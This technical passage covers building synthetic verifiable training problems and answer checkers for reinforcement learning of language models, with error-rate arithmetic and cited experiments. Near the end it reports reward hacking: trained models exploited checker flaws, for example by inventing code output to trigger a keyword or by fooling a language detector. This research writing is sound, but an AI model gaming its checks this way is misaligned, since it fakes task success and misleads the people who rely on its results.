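Suppose the code is right 80% of the time and the prose 70%, their errors are independent, and their answers match one time in ten when both are wrong. Then the probability that both are right is $a$ = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability that both are wrong is $b$ = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The filter keeps 56.6% of the problems, and about 99% of the kept answers are right.

The accuracy of the kept answers depends mostly on the two methods making independent errors. Suppose instead that both methods fail together on 15% of problems, because the question is ambiguous or invites a particular misreading, and that their wrong answers match in half of those cases. Each method is as accurate as before, so both are right on 65% of problems. They also agree on a wrong answer on 7.5%, so 72.5% of problems are kept and only about 90% of the kept answers are right. The remaining 10%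 is a high error rate for training, because the policy will be rewarded for reproducing those wrong answers.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed more often than that, and one closely related pair agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and, more worryingly, between more accurate models.

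In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Adding more models to a vote did not help. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Both results come from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers. Two wrong answers to an open numerical question should match by chance less often. But a shared misreading can produce the same wrong number in code and in prose, as it easily could with the two aces. Neither study compares code with prose, so the true rate for Loong's filter is unknown. Using models from different developers for the two solutions should help somewhat.

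The filter also discards good problems. In the independent example, 24% of all problems have correct executed answers but are discarded because the prose solver got them wrong. These are mostly the harder problems. If the prose solver is about as good as the policy, the filter removes many of the problems that the policy can't yet solve and could learn most from.

The hard problems that pass the filter also have less reliable answers. Suppose that on a difficult set the code is right 60% of the time and the prose only 10%, again with independent errors and wrong answers that match one time in ten. The filter keeps 9.6% of these problems, and only 62.5% of their answers are right. This is a realistic worry for some of Loong's domains, since the best model that CAMEL-AI tested in 2025 solved only 24.3% of the finance seeds. Using a prose solver much stronger than the policy reduces both the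 loss of hard problems and the share of wrong answers among those kept, since the questions it can solve may still be hard for the policy.

He, Liang and colleagues (*DeepMath-103K*, 2025) used a related filter for a dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems, most of them from an online forum. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve each problem three times and kept the problem only if all three answers matched each other and the original source's answer, where there was one. Agreement among the three solutions is a weak check because one model can repeat the same error. The forum's answer is more useful because it came from outside the model.

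### The form of the answer

The form of the answer affects both the filter and the reward. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so $c$ is 1. With the same independent solvers as before, the share of kept answers that are right falls from 99% to 90%.

During training, guessing on yes-or-no questions is rewarded half the time, and more often if one answer is more common. A generator that mostly writes questions with the answer "no" trains the policy to answer "no". Guessing can also distort test results. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline that always gave the most common answer within each task of Big-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The baseline scored 13.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.2%.

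A yes-or-no question can often be changed to ask for a number, which is harder to guess. Instead of asking whether a graph is 3-regular, the question can give a graph with 12 vertices and ask how many of them have degree 3. The program hardly changes, but there are now 13 possible answers instead of two. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question usually improves it too, provided the question still makes sense without them. He, Liang and colleagues discarded question types without a checkable answer and had GPT-4o rewrite conversational questions to ask for one specific number or expression, but they acknowledge that some guessable true-or-false and multiple-choice questions remain.

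The question also has to specify anything that would make two correct answers look different, such as the unit, the number of decimal places or the order of a list. If a problem still has several correct answers, the checker has to test whether the reply meets the problem's conditions, rather than compare it with a single executed answer.

### Duplicates and test questions

Generated questions tend to repeat one another, and they can also repeat the questions later used to test the model. He, Liang and colleagues used only the training portions of public datasets, but by their count, their raw collection of about 2.9 million questions still contained 90% of the problems from the 2024 AIME and 76.6% of those in MATH-500, a widely used test.

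They removed the overlap in two stages. First, they converted every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the five test questions with the closest embeddings. A language model then compared the question with each of those five, and they discarded the question if any comparison suggested a duplicate or a paraphrase. This catches rewordings that a search for matching text would miss.

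It also catches questions that are merely similar. One example pairs a forum question about the number of routes through a 20-by-20 grid with an AIME problem about paths on an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times. The second is much harder, and knowing the answer to the first doesn't reveal the answer to the second. The 90% figure therefore includes some loose matches. For a training set this is the safer error, since losing a few good questions does less harm than an unreliable test score.

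CAMEL-AI took its physics seeds from SciBench and OlympiadBench, which are benchmarks, so a model trained on variations of those questions can no longer be tested fairly on either one. Developers who hold back generated questions for their own test should hold back every question made from the same seed, so that versions of one problem don't appear in both the training and test sets.

### Starting from a program that works

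In Loong's procedure, a model writes the question first, and the program may fail to answer it. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) start with the program instead, as CAMEL-AI did for its graph seeds. They use 10,008 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, along with programs that passed the site's tests. A model reduces each problem to the bare task, then combines it with a passage from an educational web page so that it reads like an exam question. For example, a contest problem about decoding dots and dashes became a question about a library in Épinal, France, that is digitizing old telegraph records.

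The model also reads the program to find where it branches, and proposes inputs that exercise each branch. Running the program on these inputs gives the answers. The program is almost certainly correct, so the main risk is in rewriting the task as a story. If the model drops a condition, the story will describe a slightly different problem from the one the program solves. The instructions to the model are meant to prevent this by requiring that a reader be able to recover every input from the text alone.

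Rewriting the contest problems made a model much less likely to write code when the task was to work out the answer. It tried to write code in 38.7% of its attempts at the original problems and 0.7% of its attempts at the rewritten ones, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the rewritten problems. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 64.2% to 69.0%, compared with 65.1% after training on the original problems. Its average on general reasoning tests rose from 58.9% to 62.7%, while training on the original problems lowered it to 56.5%. One of the six general tests consists of their own rewritten questions, and without it the gain falls from 3.8 points to 2.5.

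### Synthetic programming problems

The policy can also learn to write programs. The checker then runs each program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so each problem needs good tests as well as a correct solution.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Synthesis*, generate such problems from existing ones. A model breaks each existing problem into elements, such as the type of data and the operation to perform, and recombines them around one central element. In their example, a problem about comparing binary strings became one about finding the worst defect in every stretch of a roll of fabric, which calls for a different algorithm. The model then writes a reference solution and a program that produces tests, and the team keeps the problem only if the solution passes.

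When the same model writes a solution and its tests, both can share a misunderstanding, so a solution that passes may still be wrong. To measure this, Zheng's team had the model write solutions and tests for 300 problems from LiveCodeBench, which already has reliable tests. The model's solutions passed its own tests on 160 of the problems. Of those 160 solutions, 90.62% also passed LiveCodeBench's tests, and the other 15 were wrong. The error rate could well be higher on newly invented problems, because no human has edited their wording.

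The tests can also be too weak. The team asks the model for solutions that are almost right, such as ones that ignore an unusual input, and strengthens the tests whenever a flawed solution passes. This raised the average number of tests per problem from about 15 to 35.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 5,000 problems from each of several sources and averaged its scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench. The average rose from 18.2% to 25.8% with the recombined problems, and to 23.2% with either TACO, a set of human-written problems, or KodCode, an earlier synthetic set. Part of the advantage may come from difficulty rather than recombination, because the seeds for the recombined problems came from the harder part of TACO, while the TACO comparison problems were a random sample.

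### Hand-written problem generators

All these methods produce problems one at a time, and any of the problems may have a wrong answer. The alternative is to write a program that can produce any number of problems of one kind. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such programs by hand. Each program, which they call an environment, has an input template, a problem generator and a checker. For sorting, the template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order, the generator picks the numbers, and the checker sorts them with ordinary code and compares the result with the model's reply.

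Teaching a language model to sort numbers is meant to develop habits of careful reasoning that the model can use elsewhere. The sorted list has no value in itself, since any computer can sort faster and without mistakes. Zeng and colleagues compare the exercise to teaching a child to multiply by hand.

The checker can be trusted partly because the environment can run code, while the policy has to reason in prose. The environment also often has only to check an answer, which can be far easier than finding one.

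Sudoku shows the second advantage. The generator starts from a complete, valid grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid, and blanks out some of the cells. This guarantees that the puzzle has a solution without anyone having to solve it. The checker tests whether every row, column and block contains each number once. It must also check that the given cells are unchanged, or a model could pass on every puzzle of that size with one memorized grid. Comparing the reply with the original grid could reject correct answers, because a puzzle made by blanking cells at random may have several solutions.

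Integration works in a similar way. The generator builds a random function, say $F(x) = x \sin x$, and differentiates it to get $\sin x + x \cos x$. The policy receives only the derivative and has to find a function that produces it. The checker differentiates the reply and compares the result with the given derivative, so it also accepts $x \sin x + 7$. A generator that picked a random function and tried to integrate it would often fail, because many simple functions, such as $e^{-x^2}$, have no elementary integral.

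Each environment also has a difficulty setting, such as the length of the list or the size of the function. Zeng's team designed the settings so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. This allows the difficulty to rise as the policy improves.

Once written, an environment produces problems for almost nothing, while curating a dataset can be expensive. He, Liang and colleagues spent $138,000 on GPT-4o and 127,000 GPU hours to reduce 2.9 million raw questions to 95,000 hard ones, or about $1.45 and 1.3 GPU hours for each hard problem. They then added 8,000 problems from an existing set. Their dataset, DeepMath, also includes three full solutions per problem, which are useful for SFT. Zeng and colleagues call their approach far more cost-efficient, but they don't put a price on their own work, which they describe as substantial.

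With the same training setup, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the 400 environments scored about two points higher on average across six reasoning tests than one trained on DeepMath-103K. The two models did about equally well on AIME problems, even though the environments were not designed to resemble mathematics competitions. The environments also helped a model that had stopped improving on its original dataset of 136,000 problems. It gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours on the environments, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 more GPU hours on the old data.

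Hand-written environments suit puzzles, algorithms and formal mathematics, where a program can state the whole problem. It is much harder to write a generator for realistic questions about a company's accounts or a patient's treatment, and a method like Loong's would be most useful for these questions.

### Letting a model write the generators

Zeng's team also tried having leading models write the environments, but found that the templates were often ambiguous, the generators were unreliable, and the checkers were prone to mishandling unexpected replies. The models also struggled to find problems that are easier to check than to solve.

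He, Weir and colleagues had more success by generating many environments and discarding the bad ones. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring". The same model reviewed the code and the questions, and got one chance to repair each environment that failed. The team then had it attempt the problems and kept an environment only if the model's success rate fell as the difficulty setting rose, which removed trivial and impossible tasks. About half of the environments passed, leaving 418. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and current ones should do better.

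The variety of problems mattered more than their number. With the total fixed at about 16,000 problems, training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks easier than Big-Bench Extra Hard. Training on 100 environments gave 69.9%, and training on 25 gave 71.2%. Since 25 environments gave a better result than 100, the choice of environments probably matters as well as their number. By contrast, Zeng's team got better results with each increase from 1 environment to 4, 16 and 256, when they tested the model on 50 environments it had never seen.

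He, Weir and colleagues also tested the idea behind Loong, that answers from code make better rewards than answers from prose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from three sources and left any errors in the rewards uncorrected. The score on Big-Bench Hard rose from 65.9% to 68.8% when the reference answers came from a model reasoning in prose, and to 74.9% when they came from programs that the model wrote and ran. Model-written checkers gave 75.2%, too small a difference from 74.9% to show which method is better. On Big-Bench Extra Hard, the source of the reward made no clear difference, and all three versions scored between 14.2% and 14.6%.

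## Checking a reply against the executed answer

On the 3-regular question, the checker only has to tell "True" from "False", but most answers can be written in many correct ways, and the checker has to accept these while rejecting wrong answers. In this section, a reply is right if its answer means the same as the executed answer, even if the executed answer is itself wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong replies that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right replies that it rejects.

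### From reply to verdict

The checker first extracts the final answer, usually from a box or another fixed place. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes taking only the answer that appears after the reasoning. Otherwise the checker might extract a guess that the model later abandoned. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites the Tülu 3 team's finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH set by up to 10 points.

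The next step, normalization, removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, a final period, or "N =" in front of the answer. It can also remove differences that matter. In many countries "3,14" means 3.14, but in another problem it could be a list of two numbers, so normalization has to depend on the type of answer the problem expects.

The checker can then compare the two answers, starting with the cheapest test. If the strings are identical, it accepts. The strings "1/2" and "0.5" are different, so the next test reads both as numbers:

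```python
from fractions import Fraction

def same_number(reply, reference, is_count, rel_tol=0.01):
    a, b = Fraction(reply), Fraction(reference)
    if is_count:
        return a == b
    return abs(a - b) <= rel_tol * abs(b)
```

Python's `Fraction` turns both "1/2" and "0.5" into exactly one half, so the function accepts the reply. It also accepts 12/36 for 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a right answer that a brittle rule can reject. A reply of "0.333" does not exactly equal 1/3, so the function needs a tolerance to accept it.

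A relative tolerance of 0.01 allows a difference of up to 1% of the reference. CAMEL-AI used this default when it checked the programs for Loong's physics seeds, and adjusted it when the published answer was less precise. A relative tolerance makes sense for a measured quantity, but not for a count. If the executed answer is 300 routes through a grid, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts every whole number from 297 to 303. Off-by-one answers start to pass when the reference reaches 100. The `is_count` setting prevents this by requiring an exact match.

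A smaller relative tolerance only raises the size at which off-by-one answers start to pass. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.0001. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports the same fault in circuit calculations, where two values passed although they were one unit off. Absolute tolerances fail when the answer is small. With a tolerance of 0.01, a checker would accept 0.0059, or even zero, for the probability of drawing two aces, which is 0.0045.

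For quantities with units, the checker has to separate the number from the unit and convert to the reference's unit before comparing. A reply of "1 km" becomes 1000 m, which matches a reference of 1000 m. A checker that deletes units would compare 1 with 1000 and reject the correct reply, and it would accept "1000 km".

Formulas need a symbolic comparison. A computer algebra system subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero, which shows, for example, that (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3 are equal. This is the slowest test and can run for a long time on a complicated expression, so it needs a time limit.

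A checker should record answers it can't judge separately from answers it rejects. One of Xin's checkers compared answers as strings, then as numbers, then symbolically. Given correct answers in different forms, it returned a verdict on 87.3% of them and accepted all of those. It could not parse the rest. Another checker compared cleaned-up strings, returned a verdict every time, and rejected 4.8%. The parsing failures need a better parser and the wrong rejections need better rules, but the two look the same in a log that shows only zero rewards.

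A reply with no final answer can reasonably earn zero, since the policy can learn to supply one. If the checker crashes, the policy is not at fault, so it is fairer to send the reply to a second checker or leave it out of the update. If the executed answer won't parse, the problem should be removed.

Replies that reach the length limit are harder to score because their reasoning may have been sound up to that point. Giving them zero adds noise to the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, leaving them out of the update instead helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

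### How often matching rules are wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on replies from a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. GPT-4o labelled which replies were right, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. On mathematics, at least 99% of the replies the checkers accepted were right (precision), and the checkers accepted 86% to 93% of the right replies on average (recall). On a more varied set of science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

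Precision depends on the policy as well as the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right replies and 1% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 replies are right, it accepts 450 right replies and 5 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.99. If only 50 of the 1,000 are right, it accepts 45 right replies and about 10 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 0.83. Precision measured on a strong model's replies is therefore a poor estimate of precision during the first weeks of training a weak one.

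In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models rejudge about 226,000 replies to mathematics problems that a common rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models considered 38.5% of the replies correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected replies, whereas a false-negative rate is a share of all the right ones. The rejected replies came from a set of about a million replies, four to each of roughly 250,000 problems. If the accepted replies were right, the checker had rejected about 87,000 of some 860,000 right replies. That is a false-negative rate of around 10%, which fits Huang's results.

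The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the answers, such as "odd" where the reference had "any odd number of participants". Formatting and notation came next, as when the reference gives a range as (−∞, −5) and the reply gives it as k < −5. In one of Xu's examples, the reference was 6.46 and the model answered 84/13 days, which is more exact. Executed answers will often cause this kind of mismatch, because programs tend to print decimals.

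Xin measured false negatives without any labeling by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Across 4,990 answers, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the kinds of rewriting that each was meant to handle. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Differences in spaces and punctuation, often only a period at the end, caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting.

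These percentages show that a few lines of normalization could remove many errors, and that a benchmark score means little without a description of the checker's configuration. They are not error rates for training, because a policy doesn't write every variant equally often.

Rules reject some correct answers because they accept only the forms that a programmer anticipated. This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Huang's team found that rules accepted a smaller share of the correct replies from stronger reasoning models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated.

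### Tests and judges

When the reply is a program and the checker runs tests on it, a faulty program passes unless a test exposes the fault. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer suite also had errors. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one study of software repairs, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

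A language-model judge reads the reference and the reply and decides whether they agree. It can accept "odd" as an answer to the question about participants without a rule written for that case. Loong uses a judge because answers in its 12 domains take so many forms. CAMEL-AI eventually wants a separate checker for each domain, which it expects to be cheaper and more reliable.

But a judge also produces more false positives than a rule. Gupta and Joshi give figures from Cai and colleagues for both kinds of checker on MATH-500. The rule accepted no wrong replies and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. The judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong replies and, surprisingly, also rejected more of the right ones, 16.2%. If half of 1,000 replies were right, this judge would reward 419 right replies and 168 wrong ones, so more than a quarter of its rewards would go to wrong replies.

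The high precision in Huang and colleagues' tests doesn't necessarily contradict this, because most of the replies were right, and even a lenient judge has high precision on such a sample. A judge with only 1.5 billion weights had a precision of 0.95 to 0.99 in those tests, but between 0.57 and 0.80 on the replies that a rule had already rejected.

Judges probably lean toward acceptance because they respond partly to how a reply looks, and a wrong answer often looks much like the right one. Huang's team add that a judge which writes out its reasoning before deciding can be swayed by irrelevant text in the reply, while one trained to give only a verdict is harder to mislead. Some judges even approve replies with no content. Gupta and Joshi mention an exception to this leniency, a 7-billion-weight reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong replies but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

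### Giving a small model the rejected replies

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so it is sensible to keep their acceptances and use a model to review only the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this purpose. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labeled examples, half of them with correct answers. The model takes the question, the reference answer and the reply's answer, and returns "True" or "False".

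Let the rule have a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a false-negative rate $\beta$. Suppose the small model accepts a share $s$ of the right replies it reviews and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The combined rates are

$$\text{false negatives} = \beta(1-s), \qquad \text{false positives} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)f$$

The second stage can only lower the false-negative rate and raise the false-positive rate. For example, Cai's rule accepts no wrong replies ($\alpha = 0$) and rejects 10.4% of right ones ($\beta = 0.104$). Suppose a small model then reviews the rejected replies, accepting half of the right ones ($s = 0.5$) and 5% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.05$). Huang's averages imply roughly these values for an untrained small model. If half of 1,000 replies are right, the review recovers 26 right replies and lets in 25 wrong ones. If only 100 are right, it recovers 5 and lets in 45. The reviewer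 therefore needs a very low false-positive rate on hard problems, where most rejections are correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu's team did not report this rate for TinyV.

With TinyV, the average score on four mathematics tests was 54.5% instead of 51.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 60.0% instead of 57.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each training step took about 6% longer. Most of the gain came from one test, HardVerify-Math, which Xu's team assembled from questions the rule-based checker was known to misjudge. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training problems were also chosen because they produced false negatives, so the benefit would probably be smaller with an ordinary dataset.

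However, the team graded those three tests with the rule-based checker, which would miss any improvement in answers it can't parse.

A version of TinyV that wrote an analysis before its verdict did about as well as one that didn't, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. This may explain why a similar design from Huang's team, which used a small reasoning model as the reviewer, increased training time by 25.7%.

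### Why a more accurate checker may help little

xVerify is a family of small models trained specifically to compare answers. Gupta and Joshi describe it as far more accurate than Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, when both judge a fixed set of replies. As the source of the reward, it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Huang's results show the same weak connection. The table gives each reviewer's average precision and recall on replies the rule rejected, followed by the scores of Qwen2.5-7B after training with both the rule and that reviewer.

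| Reviewer after the rule | Precision | Recall | Average of six mathematics tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Small reasoning model, 1.5 billion weights | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| The same model fine-tuned as a checker | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion weights | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| xVerify, 3 billion weights | 0.90 | 0.78 | – | 21.7 |

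The least accurate reviewer produced the highest average. Fine-tuning made this reviewer more accurate on the fixed replies but worse as a reward, because the policy learned to write wrong replies that the reviewer accepted. xVerify did not have this problem and produced the highest AIME score, though it was only slightly above that of the much less accurate first reviewer.

The gains are small partly because the rule already judges most replies correctly. On DeepScaleR, the training set in these runs, the rule's recall was 0.935, and adding xVerify raised it to 0.977. xVerify accepted many of the correct replies the rule had rejected, but these were only about 4% of all correct replies. The benefit should be larger where rules do badly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker mattered most when the training answers were hard to verify, and much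 less on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. On Huang's varied science questions, where the rule's recall was 0.47, adding a reviewer raised the score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.4% to 45.0%.

### Auditing a checker

An easy first test of the checker needs no replies from the policy. The developer can rewrite a few hundred executed answers as Xin did, add some that are wrong by one unit or one sign, and run them all through the checker. This finds the formatting faults before training starts.

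The main audit uses the policy's own replies. The developer draws several hundred at random, before looking at any verdicts, and has two people label each one independently. The labelers see the question, the executed answer and the reply, but not the checker's verdict, and then discuss the cases where they disagree. It helps to record separately whether the executed answer looks wrong, since no checker can fix a wrong executed answer.

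When estimating how often the checker fails, it is best to sample only one reply per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight replies to the same problem, although shared difficulty may account for part of it. With that correlation, eight replies to one problem give about as much information about the failure rate as 1.7 replies to different problems.

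Suppose the labelers find 240 right replies and 160 wrong ones in a sample of 400. The checker rejected 24 of the right replies and accepted 3 of the wrong ones, so the estimated rates are 10% and 1.9%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, shows how uncertain they are. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ replies, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

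with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives 6.8% to 14.4% for false negatives and 0.6% to 5.4% for false positives. Even if the checker had accepted none of the 160 wrong replies, the interval would reach 2.3%. Replies without a verdict need their own count, because including them as rejections would make the checker look stricter than it is.

The audit must be repeated because the policy's replies change during training. Huang's team compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's judgment on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The fine-tuned reviewer in the table agreed well with GPT-4o until about step 450, when its rewards rose sharply but GPT-4o's did not. A single audit at the start would have missed this. A reasonable schedule is one audit before training, one whenever the reward or reply length changes suddenly, and one at the end.

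Between audits, a small language model can recheck some of the rule's rejections. Cai and colleagues do this during training to get a running estimate of the false-negative rate. This doesn't detect false positives, so a person should also read a few accepted replies from each stage of training, starting with the ones that look least like earlier answers.

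## How checker errors change what the model learns

Two checkers with the same error rates can affect training very differently, depending largely on whether the policy can learn to produce the kind of reply that the checker gets wrong. If it can, the policy may stop improving or even lose the ability to do the task. Otherwise, the errors usually just slow learning.

### Random and systematic errors

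*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker's errors random if their chance depends only on whether the reply is right. For example, a checker makes random errors if it accepts one in ten wrong replies regardless of their content. Errors are systematic if they depend on other features of the problem or the reply, such as its wording or how close its answer is to the reference. A checker that rejects correct answers because they are written as fractions makes systematic errors.

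Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training because they don't depend on what the policy writes. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the output, so their rate can rise or fall as the policy learns to produce that feature or avoid it. Real checkers mostly make systematic errors, but researchers often study random ones because they are easier to analyze and easy to create by reversing verdicts at a fixed rate.

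From here on, a reply is right if it answers the problem correctly, so a wrong executed answer is another source of checker error.

### How much signal random errors leave

Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. A right reply earns $1-\beta$ on average and a wrong one earns $\alpha$. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its expected reward is

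$$p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + Jp, \qquad J = 1-\alpha-\beta$$

The factor $J$, known as Youden's index, is the difference between the average rewards of right and wrong replies. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for right replies and 0.1 for wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.7.

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. If the baseline is the average reward on the problem, $\alpha + Jp$, right replies have an average advantage of $J(1-p)$ and wrong ones $-Jp$. With a perfect checker, these would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the average advantage by $J$, which shrinks it but doesn't change which replies the update favors. If $J = 0.7$ and the policy solves a problem half the time, a right reply has an average advantage of 0.35 instead of 0.5.

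Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run with GRPO, which also divides the advantage by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards on the problem. In their simplest model, the success rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. When $J$ is above zero, the success rate rises toward 1, and halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. At zero, the checker accepts right and wrong replies equally often and the policy only drifts. Below zero, the checker favors wrong replies and the policy gets steadily worse.

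The size of the slowdown depends on how often the policy solves the problem. With $J$ at 0.7, as in the example above, learning runs at 70% of its normal speed when the success rate is 50%, but at 36% when it reaches 95%. By then few real failures are left to correct, while false negatives keep adding variation to the rewards.

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, reversed the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

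| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction in every case. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly fast, given how slowly the model learned at $J = 0.3$. Rad's team suggest that a failing model may write longer replies, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they are on the right track, so the real $J$ was probably below −0.1. The experiment doesn't establish that errors affect only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

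At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula can explain this through $\sigma$, which is about 0.19 with these false negatives and 0.44 with these false positives on a problem the model solves 13% of the time. Learning should therefore start more than twice as fast with the false negatives. Once the model succeeds on more than half of its attempts, the formula predicts the opposite order. Rad's team instead cite their result for late training, where the remaining failures shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only $1/t$ with them. But that result favors false positives, so it can't explain why false positives did more damage.

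Other experiments also found that models can tolerate many random errors, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the verdicts on 40% of the training questions reversed, compared with 75.9% when all verdicts were correct. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

With a KL penalty, checker errors can permanently lower accuracy instead of only slowing learning. Training settles where the penalty's pull toward the reference model balances the push from the reward. A smaller $J$ weakens that push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and more training doesn't raise it.

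### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira's team trained two models to solve decimal addition and subtraction problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Exact checking is easy for this task, so they could add one fault at a time to a perfect checker and still track the true reward, meaning the reward the perfect checker would give. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect checker. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 fresh problems after training.

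| Fault added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong replies at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right replies at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects replies that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects replies that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
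| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mainly delayed learning. Qwen almost caught up with the run without checker errors in every case. OLMo sometimes fell further behind, and finished 13.5 points short when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

A policy can usually learn to avoid a systematic false negative. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though much later than usual.

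Learning plateaued because the checker tolerated near misses. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get within 10% of the right answer, and the checker was accepting nearly every wrong reply. When all four rollouts on a problem earn the same reward, there is no difference in reward for the policy to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues then made the tolerance one-sided, accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong replies at the start, but the final result was worse, especially for OLMo. The model seems to have learned to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side was accepted.

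The two keywords had very different effects because each came with its own way of answering. The policy trained with "Certainly" opened its replies with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. The policy trained with "python" wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. In one example, it gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose correct value is 79.637. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward through a flaw in the check without doing the intended task.

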